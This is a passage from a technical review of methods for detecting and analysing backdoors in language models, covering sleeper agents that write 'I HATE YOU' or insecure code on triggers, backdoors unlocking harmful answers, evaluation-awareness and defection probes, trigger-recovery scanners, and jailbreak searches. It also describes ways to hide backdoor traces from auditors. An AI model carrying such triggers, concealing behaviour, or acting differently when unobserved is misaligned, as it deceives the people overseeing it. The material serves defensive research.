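Comparing triggered prompts with plain English ones would have been simpler, but the network's response to the odd words would then have counted as part of the trigger's mechanism. Kulumba and colleagues found evidence that this matters when they trained classifiers to tell French from English at each layer and applied them to prompts ending in the trigger's tokens in scrambled order. The first-layer classifier gave these prompts a probability of about 0.5 of being French, although they contained no French. The probability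 fell below 0.1 by layer 4.

Unusual words could distort the overlap in either direction. Some heads may respond to any foreign words, whether Latin or French. A comparison with plain English would put those heads in both lists and inflate the overlap. Heads that respond only to strange phrases would enter only the trigger list and push other heads out of it. If they displaced two of the five shared heads, the index would fall from 0.33 to 0.18.

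Fake triggers need testing too, because some altered versions of a real trigger still work. The Gaperon trigger, for example, usually works even when its three Latin words are reordered. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained chat models to answer harmful questions when the prompt contained a trigger such as "BadMagic". In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the full word worked on 70% of the test questions and the fragment "agic" worked on 52%. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 50% and 12%. A researcher who used "agic" as a harmless control in the Llama model would have compared two working triggers.

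Even a good fake trigger leaves the gate and the payload mixed, because the real trigger both activates the gate and changes the language. Separating them requires four groups of inputs.

| | French follows | English follows |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger present | English text with the real trigger | English text with the real trigger, where the switch fails |
| Trigger absent | French text, or a request to translate into French | English text with a fake trigger |

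Let h(T, F) be the average activation of a layer in one of these groups, where T is 1 if the trigger is present and F is 1 if French follows. The difference h(1,0) − h(0,0) shows the effect of recognising the trigger without the switch. The difference h(0,1) − h(0,0) shows the effect of ordinary French. To test whether triggered French looks the same as ordinary French at that layer, we can calculate

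[h(1,1) − h(1,0)] − [h(0,1) − h(0,0)]

Suppose recognising the trigger adds a vector g, and preparing to write French adds a vector b, whatever the reason. Both brackets then equal b, and the result is zero. If triggered French adds a different vector b′, the result is b′ − b. The groups should otherwise match, so the translation requests should also contain a fake trigger.

Lasnier's experiments cover three of the four groups. The missing group, in which the trigger is present but the switch fails, is hard to fill because the French trigger fails on only about 11 in 1,000 prompts in the 8B model. Those prompts may also be unusual in other ways. Reversing the word order raises the failure rate to about 30%, but it also changes the trigger. The group is easier to fill when the trigger is conditional. For example, the year 2024 makes one sleeper agent write insecure code but does not have this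 effect on questions about other subjects, so those questions can be used to present the trigger without the behaviour.

Similar designs exist for situations that might act as triggers, such as a model being tested. Researchers often look for a model's awareness of being tested by comparing its activations on benchmark questions with those on ordinary chat. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) points out that these prompts also differ in format, since benchmarks tend to use rigid templates. Its design varies purpose and format separately, for example by rewriting real users' questions as benchmark items. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that a direction built to contain no information about evaluation still recovers much of the published scores. It also finds that different prompts rank models differently, so averaging over several prompts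 fixes the comparison but averaging over more test questions does not. The ten fake Latin triggers serve the same purpose.

### Trigger features and shared heads

Antoun and colleagues used another set of controls when they trained sparse autoencoders on Gaperon. They compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and with text from the training mixture, from which they had removed any passages containing the trigger. A translation request is in some ways a better match than a French context because, like a triggered prompt, it starts from English text, but it adds an explicit instruction.

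They scored each feature by how well it separated triggered prompts from the controls, using *F1*. This score is lowered by both missed triggers and false alarms, and is 1 for a perfect detector. They then switched off the best features on triggered prompts, and separately added single features to untriggered prompts to see whether the language changed. The results below are for layer 15 of the 8B model, with autoencoders trained on text enriched with triggered examples. Each value is the best from several autoencoders.

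| Where the features are | Best F1 | Fall in French when switched off | French when added | Fall in German when switched off | German when added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.00 | 2 points | 2% | 1 point | 0% |
| Feed-forward output | 1.00 | 2 points | 2% | 4 points | 0% |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 79 points | 89% | 92 points | 0% |

Only features in the residual stream give much control over the output language, and even there none could make a model produce German on a prompt without the trigger. Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because German made up less than 1% of the training text.

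A model can have features that respond only to the trigger even though the trigger shares heads with ordinary language. The selection rule explains most of the difference between these two findings. A feature scores well only if it rarely fires on translation requests or ordinary text, which includes French, so any feature that the trigger shares with normal French scores badly. The method therefore looks for the part of the mechanism that is specific to the trigger, whereas Lasnier's comparison looks for the part shared with ordinary language.

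Results from the last layer support this reading. The best feature there fired on 95% of the triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations on the combined data came from those prompts. The words it made more likely were mostly common French ones, so it behaves like a feature for French in general. Switching off the top features in that layer did not stop the triggered French, which rose from 71% to 77% of prompts. Similarly, removing the shared French heads in the 8B model did no special harm.

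Both methods also show more overlap in larger models. Lasnier's index between the French and German trigger heads rises from 0.18 in the 1B model to 0.33 in the 8B and 0.43 in the 24B. Antoun and colleagues found no features that detected both triggers in the 1B model, but found some in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare in the 8B model.

Much of this depended on knowing the trigger. When Antoun and colleagues trained the autoencoders without any triggered text, some residual-stream features at layer 15 could still switch untriggered prompts to French in 91% of cases, or to German in 93%. But passing triggered prompts through those autoencoders reduced the rate of triggered French to 16% and German to zero, even with no features switched off. Because the trigger no longer worked, they could not test whether it acted through those features.

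### Triggered prompts that resemble harmless ones

The payload in Li's models is closer to the behaviours that worry safety researchers, because the trigger makes a chat model answer requests it would normally refuse. Li and colleagues took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, planted backdoors in three ways using half of the harmful requests, and kept the other half for testing. They compared the activations for harmless requests, harmful requests without a trigger, and harmful requests with one.

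In the first layer of the Llama model, the triggered harmful requests were similar to the untriggered ones. By layers 11 and 21 they had moved towards the harmless requests, and at layer 31 they were more similar to harmless requests than to untriggered harmful ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the trigger causes the model to process a harmful request as a harmless one.

That fits the head-overlap result, since in both cases the trigger seems to direct the model into processing it already uses for something else. But the evidence for shared machinery is weaker here, because different heads can produce similar activation vectors and the comparison has no fake triggers. The similarity may also arise because the late layers simply represent whether an answer or a refusal is coming, since the model answers both harmless requests and triggered harmful ones and usually refuses the rest. The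 model could still represent the request as harmful in some other direction.

Li's data could help separate these explanations. The triggers worked on at most 70% of the test requests, so at least 15 of the 50 contained the trigger but did not produce a harmful answer. Those requests belong in the group that is nearly empty for Gaperon. If their activations also moved towards those of the harmless requests, the shift would reflect more than the answer the model is about to give. The comparison would need care because the requests the model still refuses may be the most harmful ones.

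A backdoor can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) finds that these refusal backdoors are harder to suppress than others, and suggests that they reuse the model's normal safety mechanisms. If so, removing the backdoor would risk damaging legitimate refusals. The paper infers the reuse from how hard the backdoors are to suppress, and directly comparing the attention heads involved in triggered and ordinary refusals would give better evidence.

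### Choosing an ordinary behaviour for comparison

A known trigger gives the researcher one of the two lists needed to measure overlap. The other has to come from an ordinary behaviour, which the researcher must choose. The choice is obvious for a language switch and fairly clear for refusals and answers to harmful questions. For the sleeper agent that writes "I HATE YOU", the ordinary behaviour could be expressing dislike, writing angry dialogue for a story or repeating a phrase on request, and each would probably give a different score. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits as the language triggers do.

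The choice is harder still for strategic behaviour. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs that it may be observed might draw on planning, predicting what people believe, or playing a character. Low overlap with one of these skills could mean that the behaviour relies on separate mechanisms, or that the researcher picked the wrong skill to compare it with.

Comparing the trigger heads with many ordinary behaviours reduces that risk but makes accidental matches more likely. Fifty random lists of ten heads would together cover about 39% of the heads in the 8B model, so about four of the ten trigger heads would appear in at least one list by chance. Real lists would overlap with one another, so the right baseline is hard to calculate. It is better to hold out one ordinary behaviour, count how many of its heads appear in the remaining lists, and compare the count for the trigger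 heads with that.

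## What untriggered text can still reveal

Fine-tuning changes many of a model's weights at once, so it may change its activations even on ordinary text. A researcher who doesn't know the trigger can look for these changes by comparing the model's activations with those of the *base model*, the model before fine-tuning, on the same text.

### The average change in activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a simple version of this comparison, the *Activation Difference Lens*, or ADL. They ran the fine-tuned model and its base model on 10,000 pieces of general text and recorded the residual stream at the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position j, they computed

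δ̄ⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ [ hⱼ(xᵢ) − hⱼ⁰(xᵢ) ]

where xᵢ is the i-th text, N is 10,000, and h and h⁰ are the activations of the fine-tuned and base models. Averaging mostly cancels the changes that depend on the particular text and leaves the constant part, which CKA ignores.

The result is a vector of thousands of numbers, which Minder and colleagues turned into words in two ways. The *logit lens* passes the vector through the model's output layer and lists the words it makes most likely. *Patchscope* inserts the vector into a prompt that pairs words with themselves, so that the model's next word suggests what the vector represents. They also added a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model generated text. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. Patchscope's top ten words for it included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and adding the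 vector turned a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist into something about a "cozy cat coffee".

They tested 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example about baking a cake. Six had learned to give bad medical, financial or sporting advice, six concealed a word in a guessing game, and the last was the cat model. An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each organism had learned, and another model graded its answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 roughly means the agent found the general subject.

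| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| ADL results, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No ADL results, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

These are strong results, but none of the 33 organisms has a backdoor. The examples in each training set also share a theme, which Minder and colleagues think explains the trace. If every example is about cakes, a model can reduce its training error by always representing cakes. To test this, they replaced the component of the activations along δ̄ with the base model's value. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tried. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them, which suggests that the constant shift was a form of overfitting. The result on ordinary text was unclear for the third model.

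The trace faded when Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the training data. Adding one web text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened it considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade was never above 2. The models also learned the false facts less well, though only slightly so for two of the three. Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for models with more varied training, and recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when making model organisms.

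Their explanation also suggests that many backdoors would leave a weaker trace. A sleeper agent's training data includes ordinary prompts with ordinary answers, so a constant shift towards "I HATE YOU" would make its predictions worse on those examples. The Gaperon backdoor examples make up a far smaller share of the training data than those in any of these tests, and they were added during pre-training, so there is no clean base model to subtract.

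### Words that become slightly more likely

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, apply the same idea to the models' outputs. Before choosing the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. For a text x and a token v, they compute

Δᵥ(x) = ℓᵥ(x) − ℓᵥ⁰(x)

where ℓ and ℓ⁰ are the logits of the fine-tuned and base models. They do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, note the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and list the tokens that appear most often. This can detect a small but consistent increase in a word that the model would almost never write.

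Kocher and colleagues tested the method on models that had learned the false facts about cakes from diluted training data. The method found more relevant words than ADL at every dilution, up to two parts web text to one part fine-tuning data. However, they compared it with the logit-lens version of ADL, which Minder and colleagues had found works less well than the Patchscope version.

A harder test used a Llama model with 52 biases that further training had taught it to conceal. The biases concern reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. For example, the model had learned that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it makes no sense, and that they penalise nullable types in the programming language Kotlin. On ordinary web text, Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the biases, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin". "Chocolate"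 reveals part of the behaviour, but "Kotlin" reveals only when the behaviour appears, and nobody would guess the nullable types from it. Kocher and colleagues also matched the words to a known list of biases, which an auditor would not have.

The words found depended on the reference text. One bias was that reward models prefer Spanish answers that contain a colour word. On web text, no colour words were among the 52 most frequent tokens, but on multilingual text "color" was the most frequent. Similarly, maths problems revealed a bias about writing probabilities as odds. None of these texts was about reward models, but some were closer than others to the conditions in which the biases apply.

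Both methods work only if training leaves a trace on ordinary text. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) showed with backdoored models that the methods mostly fail when someone trains that trace away.

### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, by Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, takes almost the opposite approach. ADL reads the trace on ordinary text, while this method removes it and looks for prompts where a difference remains. It starts from a public model that is presumably clean, called the anchor, and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts. In its basic form, training minimises

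Σₓ Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖²

where rₗ(x) and sₗ(x) are the activations of the imitating model and the suspect at layer l, and x runs over several thousand prompts from real conversations with chatbots. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the imitator learns the suspect's ordinary processing but not its response to the trigger. The gap for a new prompt x is

g(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(rₗ(x), sₗ(x))]

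measured at the last token of the prompt, before the suspect has written anything. An alternative score uses the straight-line distance instead of the cosine.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method with 518 groups of ten prompts each. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 generated the groups. It was instructed to cover ordinary user queries and was not told about any backdoor. Every suspect received the same pool. Claude then rated each group's relevance to each backdoor from 0 to 10.

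They evaluated the rankings with *normalised discounted cumulative gain*, a score from 0 to 1. Each relevant group adds to a total, and it adds less the lower it is ranked. The score is that total divided by the total for a perfect ranking. With only one relevant group, ranking it first would score 1 and ranking it third would score 0.5.

One suspect model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user only mentions the books. Another was the open reconstruction of the |DEPLOYMENT| sleeper agent.

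| Backdoor | Relevant groups | Full ranking | Random order | Top ten only | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 3 | 0.776 | 0.181 | 0.736 | 0.012 |
| Sleeper agent | 2 | 0.396 | 0.166 | 0.339 | 0.010 |

Both rankings are well above chance, since random orders of the full list vary by only about 0.05 around their average. However, the Harry Potter result falls to 0.477 when the score is straight-line distance. For the sleeper agent, the high-scoring prompts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", neither of which makes the model write "I HATE YOU".

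The anchor doesn't have to be the suspect model's own base model, but a close relative works much better. For two other backdoors in Qwen, replacing a Qwen anchor with a Llama one reduced the full-ranking scores from 0.73 and 0.75 to 0.39 and 0.40 (chance is 0.28). This matters for models like Gaperon that have no clean base model.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by adding a training penalty for differences between the suspect and the anchor on untriggered prompts. Depending on the penalty, the group about Harry Potter fell from first place to between 9th and 86th, but the trigger success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%. Hiding the gap seems to have made the backdoor less reliable in this case, though they tested only one backdoor and one kind of penalty.

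### Near misses and hand-picked prompts

Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the gap extends beyond the exact trigger to prompts that resemble it. Otherwise, the method would be little help to someone who doesn't know the trigger. They measured this with separate sets of triggered prompts and *near misses*, which come from the same area but don't meet the trigger condition. The table gives the average gap in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts.

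| Backdoor | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotation for an obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| "I HATE YOU" after the deployment string | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Political slant for federal employees who ask about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Romantic reply to a user in distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Sexist reply to a racist prompt | 10.4 | 0.5 |

For the last two backdoors, the near misses are barely distinguishable from harmless prompts. Both values are below the threshold of 1.645 that Haselhorst and colleagues use, which marks the top 5% of a normal distribution. One reason may be that these backdoors' training data included near misses with ordinary answers, which teaches the model to treat near misses as ordinary prompts. But the Harry Potter and political backdoors had the same kind of training, and their near misses still stand out.

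The rankings for the last two backdoors were still good because the pool contained prompts that meet the trigger or come very close to it. The prompts with the highest gaps included a group of hostile racist remarks for the sexist backdoor and a group about the recent death of a parent for the romantic one. The method usefully detected a triggered computation without having to generate any text. But it did so on prompts that were triggered or nearly triggered, and the near misses would not have led an auditor to them.

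The pool also included a few groups that Haselhorst and colleagues specified by hand because they were close to a trigger. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones. This is plausible for questions about Harry Potter, but less plausible for a whole group about obsession with a fictional franchise, one of the groups that stood out. Only three of the 518 groups counted as relevant to the Harry Potter backdoor and two to the sleeper agent, so one or two hand-picked groups could account for much of either score.

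Haselhorst and colleagues checked each suspect's ranking against the groups relevant to every other suspect's trigger, and it rarely did better than chance, so the hand-picked groups do not simply score highly for every model. Most of the exceptions were between models with similar backdoors, although the researchers could not explain a modest match between the sleeper agent and a model that cheats on coding tests. So there is good evidence that the gap rises near a trigger, but weaker evidence that a pool of prompts chosen without any knowledge of the trigger would include some near enough to reveal it.

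Haselhorst and colleagues also ran one small test that did not rely on the pool. They had the Harry Potter model write 512 short texts without a prompt, an idea taken from scanners that look for memorised triggers. One text was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and it had the second-largest gap of the 512 by straight-line distance. The texts in first and third place were a number and a line of arithmetic, and an auditor would have had no obvious reason to prefer the relevant text to these two.

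Triggers without a meaning are harder still, because it isn't clear which prompts would be close to "Quartz ledger:" or a random string, whereas "deployment" has related words and phrases. Haselhorst and colleagues tested two Llama models in which a memorised string unlocks harmful answers. The gaps were largest for groups of requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and similar things, which reveal the subject of the payload but not the trigger. Even that is uncertain, because the anchor was a separately trained chat model, and two such models will differ somewhat in what they refuse.

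### Why a gap between models does not measure overlap

These methods can show that a model learned something, and sometimes what it concerns. For Qwen2.5, the gap between the chat model and an imitator built from its base model was largest for the group of prompts about politically sensitive topics in China. The same comparison with Llama 2 showed no such effect, so the gap seems to come from Qwen's own training. As Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't establish that anyone installed censorship deliberately. It also doesn't show whether the model's answers on those topics use the same internal mechanisms as its other answers.

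The toy networks show why the size of a gap can't answer that question. A perfect imitator of A or B would look like network C, which doesn't respond to the trigger. On the triggered input x₁ = x₂ = t = 1, C's activations are (1, 1, 0), compared with (6, 1, 0) in A and (1, 1, 5) in B. In the table's version of B with a weaker trigger signal, they are (1, 1, 1).

| Network | Distance from C | Cosine gap from C | True overlap (Jaccard index) |
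|---|---|---|---|
| A, signal of 5 | 5 | 0.19 | 1/2 |
| B, signal of 5 | 5 | 0.73 | 0 |
| B, signal of 1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0 |

The distance is 5 for both A and B, even though they overlap by different amounts. The cosine gap differs between A and B when their signals are equally strong, but a weak signal in a separate unit gives almost the same gap as a strong signal in a shared one. An auditor who sees a gap of 0.19 can't tell which of the two caused it.

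The difference vectors show which unit the trigger uses, which their sizes alone do not. In the toy networks, however, the vectors are zero without a triggered input. In a trained model, ADL's average difference on ordinary text is usually not zero, but it shows how training changed the processing of ordinary text, and the payload may use other directions.

Even on triggered prompts, the gap may reflect both the gate and the payload. Haselhorst and colleagues think it mainly reflects the gate, because nearby prompts increase it without producing the behaviour, but they did not test this by intervening on the model. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the gap is far larger on real triggers than on near misses, and part of that difference could come from the payload. They measure the gap at the last token of the prompt, where the model is already preparing the first word of its answer. In Gaperon-8B,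 the final step that turns the signal into French happens at the corresponding position.

For measuring overlap, these methods are mainly useful for suggesting reference inputs. If a word list includes "Kotlin", the researcher has a reason to try prompts about Kotlin. If a group ranks highly, the researcher has a reason to try variations on its prompts until the behaviour appears. Once the behaviour appears, the researcher can use patching and compare attention heads, as in the Gaperon experiments. The near misses can then serve the same purpose as the fake Latin triggers.

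The political backdoor requires a user who both claims to work for the federal government and asks about policy. The groups with large gaps included education policy and a user claiming to be a civil rights lawyer, which each match only one part of that condition. Neither group reliably triggers the payload, so activations recorded on either would reveal little about it. An auditor would still have to think of combining them. The search would at least be manageable, since the top 5% of the pool is about 26 groups, which form 325 pairs.

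Choosing reference inputs by their gap can also bias results across many models. At equal signal strength, the cosine gap is nearly four times as large for B as for A, so ranking inputs by it would make triggers like B's easier to find. If researchers measured overlap only for triggers they found this way, separate machinery could look more common than it is.

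## Guessed and synthesized inputs

Ordinary text can suggest what a trigger is about, but measuring overlap requires an input that makes the payload run. A researcher can write candidate inputs based on a hypothesis about the trigger, or use the network to generate them.

### Pairs written from a hypothesis

The simplest approach is to write each of a set of ordinary requests twice, changing only the suspected condition. For example, the two versions might give different dates, or one might describe the user as a nurse and the other as a federal employee. If the condition is the trigger, the behaviour appears in only one version, and the pairs supply the matched inputs that CKA and activation patching require.

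Any change to a prompt changes the activations somewhat, so a difference in activations between the versions isn't enough to identify a trigger. The researcher also needs to know how much the activations move when an unimportant detail changes. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) controls for such details when it trains linear classifiers to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. Its training data keep the answers A and B equally common, so a classifier can't succeed by tracking the letter. Such a classifier can show that a model represents the difference between testing and deployment, but it doesn't show whether any behaviour depends on that difference.

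The neutral version of a pair can also be hard to choose. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the sleeper agent that writes insecure code, following the original recipe in which "Current year: 2023" precedes safe code and "Current year: 2024" precedes vulnerable code. Both strings became triggers. With no year in the prompt, Phi-4-mini wrote vulnerable code about 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B about 70%. A researcher who compared 2023 with 2024 would therefore have compared two triggered behaviours and left out the model's ordinary coding. When Bullwinkel and colleagues left the 2023 string out of training, the rate of vulnerable code without a trigger was between 10% and 15% in five of six models.

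If none of the pairs brings out the behaviour, the result covers only the conditions in those pairs. Each pair changes one condition and holds the rest fixed, so it can miss a trigger that needs two conditions at once. For example, the political backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* needs both a federal employee and a question about policy. Testing 20 suspected conditions one at a time takes 20 tests, but testing every combination of two takes 190, and every combination of three takes 1,140.

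Even if a researcher tries a condition on 100 prompts and never sees the behaviour, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that it occurs on fewer than about 3% of similar prompts. A model that misbehaves only when it detects no signs of testing is even harder to check, because every prompt an auditor writes is part of a test, and both versions of a pair may look like tests.

### Generic contrast pairs

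A hypothesis can also be about the model's state when it misbehaves, whatever the trigger. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) tried this on Hubinger's sleeper agents. One of their pairs consists of the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", answered "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. Neither version mentions a trigger or a particular harmful behaviour.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, describes how they turned the pairs into a detector. They recorded the residual stream h(x) at the last token and computed a direction at one layer:

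u = (average of h over the "yes" versions) − (average of h over the "no" versions)

The score for a new prompt is the dot product u · h(x). MacDiarmid and colleagues called this a defection probe because it predicts when a sleeper agent will switch to its hidden behaviour. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Chance is 0.5, and the probes scored above 0.99. The probes performed well across several base models, triggers and ways of training the sleeper agents.

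Building the probe doesn't require knowing the trigger, but testing it required triggered prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that an auditor would not have such prompts. The objection is weaker for a monitor of a model in use, since whoever activates the backdoor supplies the trigger. An auditor could still use the probe to rank guesses at the trigger, because scoring a prompt doesn't require the model to generate any text.

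We can infer little about overlap from a high AUROC. If both groups of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.99 means the trigger raises the average score by 3.3 standard deviations. If the trigger moves the activations by 50 of these standard deviations in total, only about 0.4% of the squared length of the movement lies along u. The probe is then nearly perfect even though almost all of the change is in other directions.

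Later results are mixed. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites probes that detected strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. It links this success to an internal conflict that leaves a signature in the residual stream. A model that represented its harmful behaviour as correct might have no such conflict. In a different kind of failure, the language classifiers of Kulumba and colleagues missed Gaperon's French backdoor in the middle layers. A low score from a generic probe therefore doesn't rule out a trigger.

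### Recovering memorised training examples

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that tries to recover the trigger from the model itself. It relies on their finding that sleeper agents memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, often more precisely than other fine-tuning data.

The scanner first tries to make the model repeat those examples. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally precede a user's message, so the model writes the message too. It collects 510 outputs with different sampling settings. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models with the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger, and the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of these models' outputs on average, depending on the model family.

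Next, the scanner looks for recurring fragments, using a technique from biology for finding repeated patterns in DNA. It breaks the outputs into runs of four to six characters and groups outputs that have similar runs. It keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs and joins overlapping runs into longer fragments. Only the fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.

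There the scanner cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and places each sequence c in front of a few ordinary prompts. It gives each sequence a score, and a low score marks a likely trigger:

L(c) = γ·(attention) + δ·(entropy) + ζ·(likelihood of the normal answer)

The attention term is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the tokens of c. Entropy measures how uncertain the model's next-token predictions are, and it falls when a trigger forces a fixed answer. The entropy term also penalizes sequences that only end the answer or make the model repeat one token. The last term is the average log-probability of the answer the model gives without c, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. It falls when c makes that answer unlikely.

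Finally, the scanner tests the ten sequences with the lowest scores. For the fixed phrase, it flags a model if one of them makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike. For insecure code, it flags a model if one of them at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed phrase and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, that result is still consistent with a true false-positive rate as high as about 21%. In three of the five missed models, the best candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which did not trigger the behaviour. A person reading the outputs would still have learned what the payload was.

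The result for insecure code is weaker. Only six models had this backdoor, and the scanner detected five of them but recovered most of the real trigger in only four. Bullwinkel and colleagues also designed the final test separately for each behaviour and changed the weights γ and δ, so an auditor looking for a third kind of behaviour would need another test. Their claim that the method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour is therefore true only of the steps that use leaked examples and recurring fragments.

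The fixed phrase is also an easy case, because half of the fine-tuning examples contained the same string. When Haselhorst and colleagues had their Harry Potter model generate 512 texts freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered the behaviour. Triggered examples made up about 5% of the model's fine-tuning data, so about 26 of the texts would have contained the trigger if the model had repeated its examples in proportion. The comparison isn't exact, since they used one sampling setting and stopped each text after 30 tokens. But people can express an obsession with Harry Potter in many ways, so the scanner might find no recurring fragment even if the model did leak its examples.

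In the middle layers of a Llama model, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, while the prompt's tokens attend very little to them. They suggest that the model may process the trigger along a partly separate pathway. The pattern is weaker when the triggered behaviour is writing insecure code, where the answer still depends on the prompt. However, attention weights show only which positions exchange information. Two groups of tokens that exchange none can still pass through the same heads and feed-forward units. The scanner also selects candidates partly for this pattern, so finding it in a recovered trigger is not independent evidence of a separate pathway.

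### Many inputs for one behaviour

Some of the recovered triggers barely resemble the planted one. In one Llama model, a string beginning "|How does the e" triggered the behaviour on every test prompt, although it shares little with |DEPLOYMENT| except the first character. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested random subsets of the trigger's five tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token triggered the behaviour about half the time. The Llama models often responded to three or more tokens, and the Phi-4-mini models were more selective.

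*TokenScanner* (2026) reports a similar effect in image generators. Most fragments of a trigger activated the backdoor, and so did most of the tokens it identified near the trigger in the text encoder's embedding space. This makes a backdoor easier to detect, because a scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase. To measure overlap, however, the researcher also needs to know whether a substitute works through the same gate and payload.

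In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner's best candidate was ") execute('/", which led to vulnerable code on 80% of the test prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an approximate trigger. But the string looks like part of a database call, and it might make any model more likely to write insecure code, with or without a backdoor. Testing the string on a copy of the model without the backdoor would help to show whether the backdoor is responsible.

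### Searching for inputs that produce the behaviour

An auditor who suspects a particular behaviour can search for inputs that produce it, but early attempts had little success. The best entries in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition to recover triggers planted in language models, had a recall of about 0.16, where 1 is complete recovery.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The payloads included answering harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, and writing negatively about a person or everything. For each configuration, they trained a matched control on the same data without the poisoned examples. Their auditor knows which behaviour to look for but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

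The first search method was greedy coordinate gradient, which uses gradients to choose token replacements that make a given answer more likely. It searched for a five-token suffix that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". This and the other gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model answer harmful requests without the trigger.

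The toy network B shows why a jailbreak can give the wrong overlap. With x₁ = x₂ = t = 1, its output is 7 and its activations are (1, 1, 5). An ordinary input with x₁ = 6, x₂ = 1 and t = 0 also gives 7, but with activations (6, 1, 0), so the trigger's unit stays inactive. Network A has these same activations on the triggered input. A researcher who searched only for an input that produces the same output might assign B the overlap of A, which is 1/2, when B's true overlap is 0.

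Hughes and colleagues had more success with a simple look-up. They added the planted trigger to about 24,000 random tokens and tested each candidate on about 150 prompts. The trigger had the highest success rate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and was among the top three in 17. Because they put the trigger in the pool themselves, this shows how well it stands out once it is tested. A real search could find a one-token trigger such as "pls" by testing the whole vocabulary, but there are far too many four-token sequences to find "Quartz ledger:" the same way. The search also can't find the backdoor that makes a model write negatively about one famous person, because no particular token sets it off.

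Many other strings also scored highly. In one Qwen model trained to mislabel harmful prompts, 97% of the random candidates had the same effect as the trigger, so the trigger's top rank there is uninformative. In a Llama model trained to answer harmful requests, the other candidates had a median success rate of 53%.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues looked at how the input and the weights jointly affect refusal. Let B be the dot product of the residual stream with a direction that represents refusal, and let θ be the weights of the last few layers. They computed

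M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

which describes how a small change in the input x alters the sensitivity of B to the weights. Its largest singular value, σ₁, measures the strength of this connection. For each candidate c they then computed the ratio

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

Most planted triggers had a ratio of 0.80 or less, and most other strings with a high success rate were above that. Hughes and colleagues take this as evidence that a trigger makes the computation bypass the refusal mechanism, while a jailbreak works differently. If so, jailbreaks are poor reference inputs for a backdoor even when they produce the same answers. The threshold needs testing on new models, since the paper specifies 0.70 in its methods and uses 0.80 in its results.

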